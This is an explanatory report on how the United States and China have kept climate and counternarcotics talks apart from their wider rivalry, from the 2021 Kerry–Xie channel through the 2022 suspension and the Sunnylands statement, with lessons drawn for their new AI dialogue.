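# US–China cooperation on climate and fentanyl as a model for protecting AI talks from rivalry

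## What it means to keep one issue separate from a wider rivalry

The United States and China are the world's two largest economies and emitters of greenhouse gas. Their governments have spent most of the past decade in dispute over trade, technology, human rights and Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. Since 2021 they have still tried to cooperate on climate change, the trade in fentanyl (a synthetic opioid that traffickers make largely from Chinese chemicals) and, most recently, the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Climate cooperation had collapsed by the spring of 2025, according to *Protecting the Global Climate Agenda in an Era of China-US Competition* (The Diplomat, 2025). Work on fentanyl has stopped and restarted. On AI, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to open a new official dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according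 to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Past rivalries suggest that two countries can sometimes keep working together on one problem while they quarrel over others. *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, a brief that the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote with the Brookings Institution, draws on several historical cases, including the Cold War campaign against smallpox. Both superpowers wanted the prestige of wiping out the disease, and both had practical reasons to do it. The Soviet Union kept importing cases from India and Pakistan, and the United States was spending heavily on a vaccine that sometimes had severe side effects. But ending smallpox gave neither country a weapon or an industry, whereas AI is itself a source of military and economic power, so a method that worked for a virus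 or for carbon emissions may not carry over.

### Compartmentalization and linkage

Compartmentalization means handling one issue in its own channel so that disputes over other issues do not stop work on it. A channel is a standing arrangement for named officials of both governments to meet or exchange messages on one subject.

The opposite practice is linkage, which Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defined as a state making its course on one issue depend on another state's behaviour in a different area. Stein used simple two-player games to distinguish linkage that one state forces on another, by pressure or by threat, from mutual linkage, which suits states that would both do worse by acting independently.

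Linkage can be a pure bargaining tactic. Between 1969 and 1972, President Richard Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States by tying the matter to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture still under American occupation. The two issues were connected only because Japan wanted Okinawa back and the United States wanted fewer textile imports. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, uses the episode to argue that negotiators can link issues that have no natural connection.

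In other cases the issues are connected in fact, which scholars call substantive linkage. A tariff on solar panels changes the cost of cutting emissions, whatever its purpose. The United States restricts the advanced processors that developers need to train powerful AI systems, so talks about the dangers of those systems will eventually turn to the hardware. Compartmentalization is a reasonable response to tactical linkage because the two sides can agree to leave the unrelated matter out. When the linkage is substantive, a separate channel can postpone discussion of the other subject, but that subject will still affect the talks.

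The distinction between substantive and tactical linkage can be hard to apply. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas examined how governments come to link issues and argued that the boundaries of an "issue" shift as knowledge and political goals change. He also acknowledged that Robert Rothstein, on whose research part of the article relies, saw the linkage in a UN commodity programme as essentially tactical, a way to hold a coalition of developing countries together. People who know a negotiation well can therefore disagree about which kind of linkage it involves. *The Role of Issues in Negotiation*, Druckman and Wagner's later review of experiments and case studies, keeps the distinction and notes that linking can involve subtracting issues as well as adding them.

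Linking issues can sometimes help a negotiator reach a deal, as a small example adapted from Musgrave's model shows. Suppose a president needs the consent of both Congress and a foreign government on two issues, each scored from 0 to 1. Congress wants 1 on both and the foreign government wants 0 on both. Present policy is at 0.75 on trade and 0.25 on security, and the president would like 0.5 on each. The trade compromise fails on its own because Congress loses by it, and the security compromise fails on its own because the foreign government does. The two compromises pass as a package because each side ends up closer to what it wants, with its straight-line distance from its preferred outcome falling from 0.79 to 0.71.

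The drawback is that each half of the deal now depends on the other, so a party that feels cheated on security can withdraw what it gave on trade. Compartmentalization gives up such bargains to protect each issue from disputes over the other. It also takes some political strength. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had similar leverage over Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, whose textile exports also threatened American producers, but they refused to use it despite pressure from inside and outside the administration. Musgrave concludes that an executive's independence may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it.

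### Where the two governments started

Washington has usually asked to treat shared problems on their own, while Beijing has usually said that no issue can be separated from overall relations. Both governments stated these positions within the first nine days of Joe Biden's presidency. On 27 January 2021, John Kerry, the new US climate envoy, called climate a "critical standalone issue" and said that the two countries had to find a way to compartmentalize, according to a White House briefing transcript (2021). He added that the United States would never trade its complaints about matters such as intellectual property and the South China Sea for anything to do with climate. A day later, a Chinese spokesperson replied that cooperation in specific areas was closely linked with relations as a whole, unlike flowers that bloom in a greenhouse through the winter (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs,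 *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021). Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said that an "oasis" of climate cooperation could not survive in a desert (quoted in Shi, *Climate crisis*).

The Chinese argument has some force. A government that believes a rival is trying to contain it has reason to ask why it should help with that rival's priorities, and Kerry's promise to trade nothing for climate cooperation meant that Beijing could expect no concessions on other issues. The historical cases that CSIS collected also partly support Beijing's view, since in each of them national leaders' decisions shaped how much room there was to cooperate. The American reply, which Kerry gave to reporters in September 2021, was that climate is a global challenge and not a "geo-strategic weapon or tool" (Axios, 2021). On that view, China would be cutting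 emissions for its own benefit and should not need concessions in return.

Critics in Washington object instead that a separate track could weaken the US bargaining position. In *China's Climate Cooperation Smokescreen*, Collins and Erickson warned that climate negotiations could draw the United States into giving up vital interests at the outset without matching Chinese concessions. CSIS describes a broader concern that wanting China's help at all gives Beijing leverage, because Beijing can ask Washington to ease off on other issues in return. If that is right, the side that wants separation more is weaker in the talks.

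Neither government has been consistent about keeping issues separate. The Diplomat's *With Kerry in Beijing, China Signals It Will Go Its Own Way* (2023) points out that China regularly asks India to set their border dispute aside so that other business can proceed, and asks the same of Southeast Asian countries over the South China Sea. The United States linked trade to fentanyl in 2025 by imposing tariffs on Chinese goods over the drug. It seems safer to read the two positions as habits that serve each side's interests than as fixed doctrines.

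### Three questions for judging a channel

Officials like to call talks "constructive" and critics like to call them empty. Three questions give a steadier measure:

1. Did the channel keep meeting after an outside shock?
2. Did it produce commitments that the two governments carried out?
3. Did either side use it as a price for something else?

An outside shock is an event unrelated to a channel's subject that puts the channel under pressure, such as a new tariff or a politician's trip to Taiwan. Regular meetings in a calm year are little evidence that a channel could survive such a shock. It also matters how a channel stops. A suspension is an announced halt that the side that announced it can lift, perhaps in exchange for concessions. Other channels lapse because nobody calls the next meeting. The clearest suspension came on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House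 of Representatives, visited Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists three sets of military talks that Beijing cancelled and five other kinds of cooperation that it suspended, including climate and counternarcotics.

Keeping the meetings going achieves little if they change nothing, so carried-out commitments count separately. Outsiders can check a commitment only if they know who is supposed to do what. As of mid-November, the September 2026 agreement on a line for reporting serious AI incidents did not yet meet that standard, because public statements left out who would staff the line and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

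The hardest thing to establish is whether a government has used a channel as a bargaining chip, because governments rarely publish their bargains. A concession shortly before a channel opens suggests this, as does a threat to close one during an unrelated dispute. But timing alone can mislead, because a general improvement in relations may produce both the concession and the channel.

### Export rules and unofficial talks

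Much of what the two sides might offer or demand in exchange for a channel falls under American export law. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. A listing can cut off American equipment and parts, so removal is something Beijing may want and Washington can offer. Chip controls are US limits on selling or renting advanced AI processors to Chinese users. They cover renting because a developer can use a processor in a distant data centre without owning it. Washington defends both the list and the controls as security measures, while Beijing regards them as part of an effort to hold back its development. Chip controls were still in dispute when President Donald Trump reached Shenzhen for a summit on 18 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

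Some contact takes place outside formal government channels. Track 2 talks are between experts who do not represent their governments, often former officials, while track 1.5 talks also include serving officials. Such meetings let people try out ideas before anyone has to defend them in public. In March 2024, CSIS and Brookings held one in Bellagio, Italy, on farming methods suited to a changing climate. It lasted four days instead of the usual one or two so that participants could get to know one another.

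The rivalry also affects unofficial (Track 2) talks. Chinese participants told the organisers that they feared interrogation at the American border, and many Americans have become wary of travelling to China since it detained two Canadians from 2018 to 2021. Participants on both sides also see less interest from officials in new ideas, and a Chinese expert who offers one without being asked may harm their career.

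### The Woodside summit of November 2023

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Bali, Indonesia, in November 2022, and climate talks were due to resume afterwards, according to The Wire China. Semafor's *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation* recounts that a Chinese balloon's flight over the United States then undid much of the progress, and that repairing the damage took months of official visits. The two presidents next met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California.

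The climate agreement came a day before the fentanyl one. Kerry and the Chinese climate envoy, Xie Zhenhua, negotiated the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) at the Sunnylands estate in southern California from 4 to 7 November, according to IISD, and the two governments held it back until 14 November. Li, in *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*, treats the statement as the culmination of several months of climate diplomacy.

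At Woodside the presidents agreed to set up a working group on counternarcotics, resume high-level military contacts and begin government talks on AI. They also welcomed the climate envoys' work. By then, much of Beijing's list of August 2022 had been or was due to be reversed. All three sets of cancelled military talks were to return, as was counternarcotics cooperation, and the climate talks had already resumed.

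The two governments described the counternarcotics group and the AI talks differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the group will deal with fentanyl, precursors (the chemicals used to make such drugs) and pill presses, and the talks with the risks of advanced AI systems. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists both items but doesn't mention fentanyl or AI risk. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the AI result modest and noted that the form and substance of the talks were unclear.

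The wider disputes remained unresolved. Xi asked the United States to stop arming Taiwan and complained that export controls and sanctions were stifling China's technological progress. Biden replied that the United States would continue to prevent advanced technology from being used against its security. *Biden and Xi agree to curb illicit fentanyl and restart military communications* (Madhani, Long and Tang, 2023) reported progress on two issues and wide disagreement on many others.

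The Woodside summit fits both theories of cooperation. Each subject got its own channel, and the presidents agreed to the channels without settling Taiwan or technology, much as Kerry had hoped in 2021. But the new channels all began at one summit because relations in general had improved, which fits what Beijing had said all along. That shared start also meant that a falling-out between the leaders could disrupt every channel at once. The counternarcotics group, which the White House described as a key outcome of the summit, at least met promptly, on 30 January 2024.

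### Timeline, 2021 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27–28 January 2021 | Kerry asks to compartmentalize climate; Beijing declines |
| April 2021 | Joint US–China climate statement |
| September 2021 | Kerry's second visit to China as envoy |
| 5 August 2022 | China suspends climate talks and counternarcotics cooperation |
| October 2022 | Washington introduces broad chip controls |
| 14 November 2022 | Biden and Xi meet in Bali |
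| February 2023 | US forces shoot down the Chinese balloon |
| 16–19 July 2023 | Kerry and Xie meet in Beijing |
| 14 November 2023 | Sunnylands statement |
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside summit |
| 30 January 2024 | First meeting of the counternarcotics working group |
| 14 May 2024 | First official AI talks, in Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima |
| 4 February 2025 | First US tariff over fentanyl takes effect |
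| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea |
| 26 September 2026 | The two governments announce the AI Dialogue and the incident channel |
| 18 November 2026 | Trump arrives in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific summit |
| December 2026 | G20 summit near Miami, the next planned meeting, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) |

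## The Kerry–Xie climate channel, 2021 to 2022

In January 2021 Beijing rejected Kerry's request to treat climate as a separate subject, but its envoy, Xie Zhenhua, more or less did so until August 2022. He and Kerry kept meeting and drafting joint texts while their governments quarrelled over sanctions, human rights and Taiwan.

### Two envoys and their teams

Kerry and Xie were both in their seventies, had known each other for more than 20 years and came out of retirement to take their posts, according to Energy Bulletin. In 2014 Kerry was secretary of state and Xie was deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. They helped bring about that year's joint climate announcement by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, says Li Zheng, a climate scholar at Tsinghua University, quoted in the university's *New faces set to lead China-U.S.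 climate ties*. The announcement prepared the way for the 2015 Paris Agreement.

Each man could claim his president's support. Biden's executive order of 27 January 2021 gave Kerry the authority to drive the process abroad, as his colleague Gina McCarthy put it at that day's White House briefing. Xie's official title at the Glasgow climate conference was "President Xi Jinping's special representative", according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 11 November 2021* (2021). But Kerry's remit covered only climate, so he could only relay Chinese complaints about other matters to Washington. This kept side bargains out of the talks but left him in what Shi called an almost impossible position.

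Most of the work took place online. Xie counted two sessions in China and almost 30 virtual meetings over the ten months before the Glasgow declaration, according to Sixth Tone's *China at COP26* (2021). The Wire China reports more than three dozen negotiating sessions. The figures are compatible, since Xie's count seems to leave out a meeting in London and the near-daily talks in Glasgow.

In Glasgow the two teams met in each other's delegation offices. Kerry and Xie talked through interpreters about their grandchildren and Xie's garden before turning to coal and methane. Their staffs worked on two tracks, one for the UN negotiations and one for a bilateral declaration that only a small circle knew about. The European Union's climate chief learned of the declaration an hour before its release, according to Deccan Herald's *How China's deal with US helped avert COP26's collapse*.

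Xie called his working rule with Kerry the "comfort principle", which Li explains as looking after the other side's core interests and not crossing its bottom line. In practice this was compartmentalization between two individuals who each knew which requests the other could not grant. It depended a good deal on the years they had had to learn those limits.

### The Shanghai statement, April 2021

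Kerry and Xie met in Shanghai on 15 and 16 April 2021 and issued a joint statement the next day. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-China Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021) commits the two countries to cooperating "with each other and with other countries" on the climate crisis. Legal Planet's *Common Ground on Climate* (2021) highlights the near-term actions. Each country would develop a long-term strategy for carbon neutrality, and both would promote clean energy investment in developing countries. Both would also carry out the Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling.

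The rest of the statement was largely an agenda, in which the envoys agreed to keep discussing action in the 2020s on power, industry, buildings, farming, transport, methane, aviation and shipping. Liu (2021), in *On U.S.- China Joint Glasgow Declaration*, describes the statement as a framework that the later declaration turned towards action.

Li Shuo, then a climate policy officer at Greenpeace East Asia, pointed out in The Diplomat's *Li Shuo on China-US Climate Diplomacy* (2021) that this was the first bilateral climate statement to omit "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that places heavier duties on rich countries. He took the omission as a sign that China was more willing to accept responsibility, as Washington had long wanted.

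### Tianjin, September 2021

Kerry returned to China at the start of September for talks with Xie in the northern port of Tianjin. He also spoke by video link with more senior figures, first Foreign Minister Wang Yi on 1 September, then Vice Premier Han Zheng and Yang Jiechi, the Communist Party's top foreign policy official, on 2 September. According to The Japan Times, Wang described the in-person meetings as a sacrifice China was willing to make, telling Kerry that everyone who met him would spend two weeks in quarantine.

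Kerry asked his hosts to rise above politics and treat climate as a stand-alone issue. He also pressed them on coal. China had added more than 200 gigawatts of coal power in five years and was planning about as much again. Buckley and Friedman reported in *U.S.-China strain creeps into climate talks* that Kerry said building all of it would undo the rest of the world's effort to limit warming to 1.5°C.

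*Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records Wang's answer. He said relations had worsened sharply, mainly because the United States had made "a major strategic miscalculation about China". The American side wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, he said, but with desert all around it, "sooner or later, the 'oasis' will be desertified". He said it was up to Washington to act, and asked the United States to stop "containing and suppressing" China and to respond to China's "two lists" and "three bottom lines".

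Those demands dated from 26 July, when Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, visited the same city. Xie Feng, a vice foreign minister, gave her one list of American "wrongdoings that must stop" and another of individual cases that concerned China. In the first, China called on Washington to revoke visa restrictions on Communist Party members and their families and to lift sanctions on Chinese leaders, officials and government agencies, China Daily reported. Wang then set out the bottom lines: the United States must not try to subvert China's political system, obstruct its development or violate its sovereignty and territorial integrity. Caixin Global's *China Urges U.S. to Lift Sanctions, Visa Restrictions on Chinese Citizens* (2021) gives them in full.

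None of those demands concerned emissions, but Chinese officials made one further request at Tianjin that did. They wanted Washington to lift sanctions on solar panel makers in exchange for greater climate cooperation, according to Dou (2021). Yang was less specific, asking the United States to "rectify wrongdoings" and adding that cooperation "must be two-way and mutually beneficial" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry*, 2021).

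The visit produced no joint text, but China's environment ministry called the talks "candid, in-depth and pragmatic", and the envoys agreed to meet again before Glasgow. A week later Biden and Xi discussed climate, among other subjects, in a phone call of about 90 minutes, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 16 September 2021* (2021). Later that month Xi told the UN General Assembly that China would stop building coal power plants abroad.

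Li Shuo credits engagement for that last step, arguing that China would otherwise have been in no hurry to give up profitable business. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove that Kerry's visit made the difference. Li also asked what China had received from Washington in return, and implied that the answer was nothing. Beijing had stated its terms at Tianjin, but it continued the talks without getting them.

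### Beijing's case and the solar dispute

Kerry found the solar complaint the hardest part of Beijing's argument to dismiss. Stanway (2021) reports in *China says climate talks with U.S. envoy Kerry were 'candid, in depth'* that Kerry acknowledged the Americans were telling China to do more to cut emissions while sanctions made its solar panels harder to sell. The solar complaint was substantive linkage, whereas the demand to lift visa restrictions on party members was closer to tactical linkage.

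Beijing also doubted that Washington would keep its word. Xie told reporters in Glasgow that President Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement had delayed the multilateral process by five years. Li Shuo, who does not speak for the Chinese government, similarly complained that the United States habitually promised too much. For example, it had not yet ratified the Kigali Amendment, although China had. The *Global Times*, a party-run tabloid, also expressed resentment, writing that America "lowers the drawbridge when it needs it" and raises it afterwards.

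Washington defended the sanctions as unrelated to climate policy. They targeted companies it accused of using forced labour in Xinjiang, the western region where it says the authorities abuse Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. China calls the accusation a lie. Some in Congress considered the issue too serious to set aside for any climate agreement. At a hearing before the sanctions, Republican congressman Michael McCaul asked Kerry how he could ensure that slave labour would never be part of America's climate solution. Kerry agreed that it was a problem (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Warns Kerry CCP Human Rights Abuses Cannot be Compartmentalized*). After Tianjin, the Washington Examiner accused him in a headline of taking Beijing's side (*John Kerry echoes China’s argument that human rights sanctions threaten climate talks*). Kerry's job depended on keeping climate talks separate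 from other disputes. Wang Yi and McCaul both rejected that separation, though they had opposite aims.

Alex Wang, a climate expert at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised a different objection to Beijing's position in *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* (Stanway, 2021). Chinese leaders had long said that they acted on climate because it benefits China and the world, not because of foreign pressure. If so, Wang argued, tension with Washington should not slow them down. This is a good argument about China's domestic cuts, but a weaker one against withholding joint work, such as comparing methane data or coordinating positions before a UN summit. China could stop that work without changing any of its own targets.

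Some Chinese officials took a softer line than Wang. In early 2021 Xie had written that carbon neutrality could be "the starting point" for removing obstacles in US–China relations (Xie, in *Converting Rivalry into Win-Win Cooperation*). Qin Gang, the ambassador in Washington, was still saying in March 2022 that climate cooperation could bring "positive energy" to the relationship (The Diplomat). They thought climate cooperation might improve the wider relationship, while Wang thought poor relations would undermine climate cooperation.

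### The Glasgow declaration, November 2021

The envoys announced their second joint text on 10 November 2021, in the last days of COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The two governments posted it online at the same time, and the envoys held separate press conferences, Xie first, according to Legal Planet's *Making Sense of the US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration* (2021).

Methane took up the most space in the declaration. Both countries agreed to develop more national and local measures against it before the next UN conference, a year later, and China said it would write a national action plan. It is unclear whether the plan had a deadline. Dialogue Earth's *China and the US give surprise declaration on climate cooperation* reported that China had promised it before the next conference, but Sixth Tone found no firm date. The two sides also intended to meet in the first half of 2022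 to discuss measuring and reducing methane.

According to Linklaters' *COP26*, each government promised to enforce its ban on illegal imports linked to forests, and both undertook to publish their 2035 climate plans in 2025. China repeated that it would reduce coal consumption between 2026 and 2030, and added that it would "make best efforts to accelerate this work". In *The US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s*, the climate think tank E3G judged that the text contained no new commitments on coal. The two governments also planned a "Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s", which would bring officials and outside experts together regularly. E3G said the group was due to hold its first meeting in the first half of 2022.

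Liu compared the declaration with the Shanghai statement and found that it no longer listed farming, low-carbon transport, aviation or shipping. He asked Wang Yi, a climate scholar in the Chinese delegation who shares the foreign minister's name, how the two sides had chosen the subjects. Wang said they had looked for common ground in each country's existing policy documents. His account suggests that the negotiators mostly wrote down what each government already planned, then set up ways to work on it together. Such a text is easier to agree on in a bad year because it requires less of its signatories.

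Experts agreed that the terms fell well short of the 2014 announcement, which had set new targets for both countries. Thom Woodroofe, a former climate diplomat, thought the new agreement was in many ways as large a step, given the state of US–China relations. Bernice Lee of Chatham House, a British think tank, suggested that Beijing may have used the statement to avoid blame for any failure in Glasgow. In Axios' *China’s Glasgow gambit* (2021), she called the agreement "the floor, not the ceiling" of possible cooperation.

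The joint announcement did have some effect on the conference. In the final hours China pushed to weaken the language on coal, and the text changed from a "phase-out" of coal power to a "phase-down". A senior EU official told reporters that China had threatened to bring down the talks and that its deal with the United States kept it from going that far. This is one official's account, and the small island states still lost the stronger wording. Within 48 hours of the announcement, the senior party official Han Wenxiu told reporters in Beijing that China must avoid "rushing for success" on its climate goals.

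### The shocks of 2021

By then, the channel had already survived considerable tension between the two countries. In *Sherman visit shows US' condescending attitude does not work on China*, Xin (2021) lists American sanctions on Chinese officials over Hong Kong and the landing of US military aircraft in Taiwan, both before Sherman's July visit. Energy Bulletin adds China's hypersonic weapons tests that summer and its growing activity around Taiwan. At Glasgow, Biden said that Xi had made a "big mistake" by staying away, and a Chinese spokesman told the United States to face its historical responsibilities.

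| Outside shock | What the envoys did next |
|---|---|
| January 2021: the US secretary of state calls China's treatment of minorities in Xinjiang genocide | Met in Shanghai in April |
| By July: Hong Kong sanctions; US military aircraft land in Taiwan | Met in Tianjin in September |
| By September: US sanctions on Chinese solar companies | Argued about them in Tianjin, then met in London |
| Summer and autumn: Chinese hypersonic tests and activity around Taiwan | Continued negotiating the Glasgow text |
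| Early November: Biden criticises Xi's absence from Glasgow | Met almost daily and issued the declaration |

The channel succeeded in 2021 by the first measure, which is whether it keeps meeting after a shock. But the year was an easier test than it looks. Both governments wanted results to present in Glasgow, and the conference gave them a deadline. Although several of these disputes concerned Taiwan, none involved a visit there by an American politician of Pelosi's rank.

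Progress slowed after the Glasgow conference. Kerry and Xie did not meet in person again until May 2022, when they shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Global Times' *China, US climate envoys meet in Davos amid tensions* (2022). Chinese scholars quoted in the article were still complaining about American efforts to limit China's advantage in solar energy, and they doubted that Washington could pass climate legislation. CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* concludes that work to carry out the declaration "languished" because of the wider rifts between the two countries.

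### The break of August 2022

Pelosi visited Taiwan in the first week of August 2022 (The Wire China mistakenly dates the visit to April). On 4 August, China began missile tests and other military exercises near the island, according to The China Project's *Beijing imposes eight countermeasures and sanctions Pelosi over visit to Taiwan*. The next day, China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on Pelosi and eight countermeasures against the United States.

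The three cancelled military contacts were a planned talk between theatre commanders, the regular defence policy talks, and meetings under an agreement on safety at sea. Beijing also suspended civilian cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and narcotics. Climate came last on the list, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described that item as "talks on climate change", whereas it used "cooperation" for the other four. China was stopping its climate discussions with Washington without changing its own climate policies.

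The ministry did not explain why it had chosen climate, but it was probably because Washington cared about it so much. At Tianjin, Kerry had told Han Zheng that there was "no way" to solve the crisis without China's full engagement (The Garden Island's *US envoy Kerry says China crucial to handling climate crisis* (2021)). Xie Feng had said in July 2021 that the Americans came asking for help on climate, as well as on Iran and the Korean Peninsula. Suspending the talks therefore hurt the Biden administration on a stated priority. It also did China little harm, whereas halting trade, which was not on the list, would have done it a great deal.

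A more charitable reading is that Beijing was following a rule it had stated openly. Wang had warned eleven months earlier that climate cooperation could not outlast a general collapse in relations, and Beijing regards Taiwan as the most sensitive issue. The two explanations are compatible, since a government can believe that cooperation depends on the wider relationship and still choose to suspend the cooperation whose loss would hurt the other side most.

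The break also exposed a weakness that trust between the envoys could not fix. Kerry had kept his promise not to trade other issues for climate, and nothing had gone wrong in the talks themselves. The cause was a trip by the Speaker of the House, which neither Kerry nor the president could control.

### Informal contact and the return to Beijing

The suspension stopped formal talks for a little over eleven months, but the two men stayed in touch. Dimitri de Boer of the environmental law group ClientEarth said their friendship allowed the countries to continue "an informal climate dialogue" despite the tensions and helped to bring back the official one. He was quoted in an admiring article on the envoys' retirement and gave no dates or subjects for the informal talks. It is reasonable to conclude that the two kept in contact, but less clear whether they discussed anything of substance.

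Biden and Xi created the political opening when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022 and gave climate some priority, though Bland, in *The World Needs Sino-American Climate Cooperation*, cautioned that most progress was still domestic. She thought signalling cooperation suited both leaders' agendas at that moment, even though they had not put their differences aside. Kerry did not travel to Beijing for talks until 16 to 19 July 2023, eight months later and after the balloon dispute. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, and Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, had gone before him.

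Kerry and Xie talked for about four hours on the Monday, according to Hong Kong Free Press, and Kerry wrote afterwards that both countries must act urgently on coal and methane. He also met Premier Li Qiang and Wang Yi. Wang greeted him as an "old friend" and repeated the argument from 2021 in gentler terms. He said he hoped Washington would pursue a "rational, pragmatic, and positive China policy" and handle Taiwan properly.

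The visit ended without a joint statement or any specific commitment. The Diplomat concluded that a general thaw had made the talks possible and that climate cooperation no longer seemed able to advance on its own. The order of the visits supports that view, because the climate envoy arrived third, after the officials responsible for foreign policy and the economy. Xi did not meet Kerry. At a national conference on environmental protection that week, Xi said that China alone would decide the path and pace of its carbon goals, "free from outside interference".

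## The Sunnylands statement and what became of it

Four months after Kerry's visit to Beijing, he and Xie agreed on a joint statement of 25 paragraphs, on subjects from power stations to plastic waste. It gave the climate channel a regular structure for the first time. The channel continued after both men's careers had ended and through a round of American tariffs, but ended after the American election of 2024.

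### What the envoys agreed

In the statement, Kerry and Xie decided to "operationalize" the Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s, which they had planned in Glasgow two years earlier. They gave it five subjects: the energy transition, methane, deforestation, the circular economy (reusing and recycling materials), and low-carbon states, provinces and cities. The two envoys would lead the group jointly, and officials from the relevant ministries would take part. It would compare policies and technologies, set up joint projects and evaluate how well both countries were carrying out their three joint texts.

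On electricity, the envoys supported the goal of tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030, which the G20 group of large economies had endorsed that September. They also intended to build renewables at home fast enough to speed up the replacement of coal, oil and gas generation. From this they "anticipate post-peaking meaningful absolute power sector emission reduction" in the 2020s. This means emissions from power stations should peak and then fall before 2030, though the wording is closer to a forecast than a promise. The Chinese version, in Tsinghua University's *关于加强合作应对气候危机的阳光之乡声明* (2023), is a little looser still, because it puts the reference to the 2020s at the start of a long sentence, which weakens the link between that decade and the fall in emissions.

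The firmest language concerned the climate plans for 2035. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution. Kerry and Xie said both countries' next plans would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases and align with the Paris temperature goal. A technical group would start work at once to help each side develop methane measures or targets for its plan. The two countries also intended to cooperate on nitrous oxide and the refrigerant gases that the Kigali Amendment covers.

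Each country would "aim to advance" at least five large "cooperative" carbon-capture projects by 2030. Such projects trap carbon dioxide at a factory or power station, then use it or store it underground. The envoys did not define "cooperative" or say how far a project must get to count as advanced, which makes this commitment hard to check despite the numerical target.

Two further promises had early deadlines. The United States, China and the United Arab Emirates would invite other countries to a summit on methane and other greenhouse gases besides carbon dioxide at COP28, the UN climate conference in Dubai that December. The United States and China also planned a high-level event for states, provinces and cities in the first half of 2024.

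### New promises, old promises and coal

Much of the statement repeated what each government already intended to do. Both countries had national methane plans, though China had published its own only days earlier, and both had promised in Glasgow to enforce their bans on illegal imports linked to forests. The statement also restored the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which had been missing from the Shanghai statement.

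Li Shuo found no groundbreaking domestic commitment from either side, unlike in the Obama-era joint statements, and attributed this to limited political room in both countries and the state of relations between them. But Li saw notable progress on two points. China had been ambiguous about what its targets covered, and a plan for all greenhouse gases would give it the same type of target as developed countries. China had also promised only that its carbon emissions would peak before 2030, and it was willing for the first time to discuss what would happen after the peak, at least in the power sector.

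Hultman, Cui and colleagues at the University of Maryland were more enthusiastic. In *The new U.S.-China climate statement*, they found "substantial new areas of commitment" and thought the sentence on the power sector clarified China's plans for actually cutting that sector's emissions by 2030. Li's more cautious reading seems better, given how weak the verb is. The Maryland team's centre also runs a large programme on US–China climate work, so it had some stake in the channel's success.

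Almost everyone agreed that methane was important. David Waskow pointed out in the World Resources Institute's *US and China Resume Climate Cooperation Ahead of Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023) that China emits more of it than any other country and had left it out of its earlier Paris commitment. Waskow was less impressed by the carbon-capture projects, the statement's only specific target, because carbon capture would provide only a small part of the cuts the world needs.

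Waskow was mainly disappointed that the two countries had not mentioned the need to move away from fossil fuels this decade. The statement mentions coal twice, once as something that renewables will replace and once in a list of topics on which COP28 "should send signals". But it sets no limit on new coal plants and no date for closing old ones. China had more than 130 gigawatts of new coal capacity under construction at the time, according to Hultman and colleagues. Kerry had pressed his hosts on coal in both Tianjin and Beijing, so this was the main American request, and he did not get it. The United States, which relies heavily on gas for its electricity, did not offer to limit gas either.

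Beijing could answer that it had never agreed to negotiate its energy policy with Washington. Xi had made the same point in July, and the statement twice refers to the "nationally determined nature" of climate plans. Beijing's coal pledge from Glasgow still stood because the two sides reaffirmed the earlier texts.

### What reached the Dubai outcome

Li called agreement between the two countries before the conference a kind of "insurance" for it, but warned that the statement only touched on many of the disputed issues. The main business in Dubai was the first global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, and the envoys had written out in some detail what they thought its decision should contain.

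Parts of that list did appear in the final decision. It encouraged countries to submit 2035 plans that cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, which is very close to the envoys' wording. It also called for tripling renewable capacity by 2030. The G20 had endorsed that global goal two months before Sunnylands, and neither the US nor China committed itself to tripling, as Li noted. Dimitri de Boer of ClientEarth therefore overstated Kerry and Xie's role when he credited them with the goal in China Daily's *New faces set to steer Sino-US climate ties*, saying that they had agreed for both sides to triple their capacity and that COP28 had then adopted the target for the world. It is more plausible that the statement made the goal safer, since other delegations knew that the two largest emitters would not oppose it.

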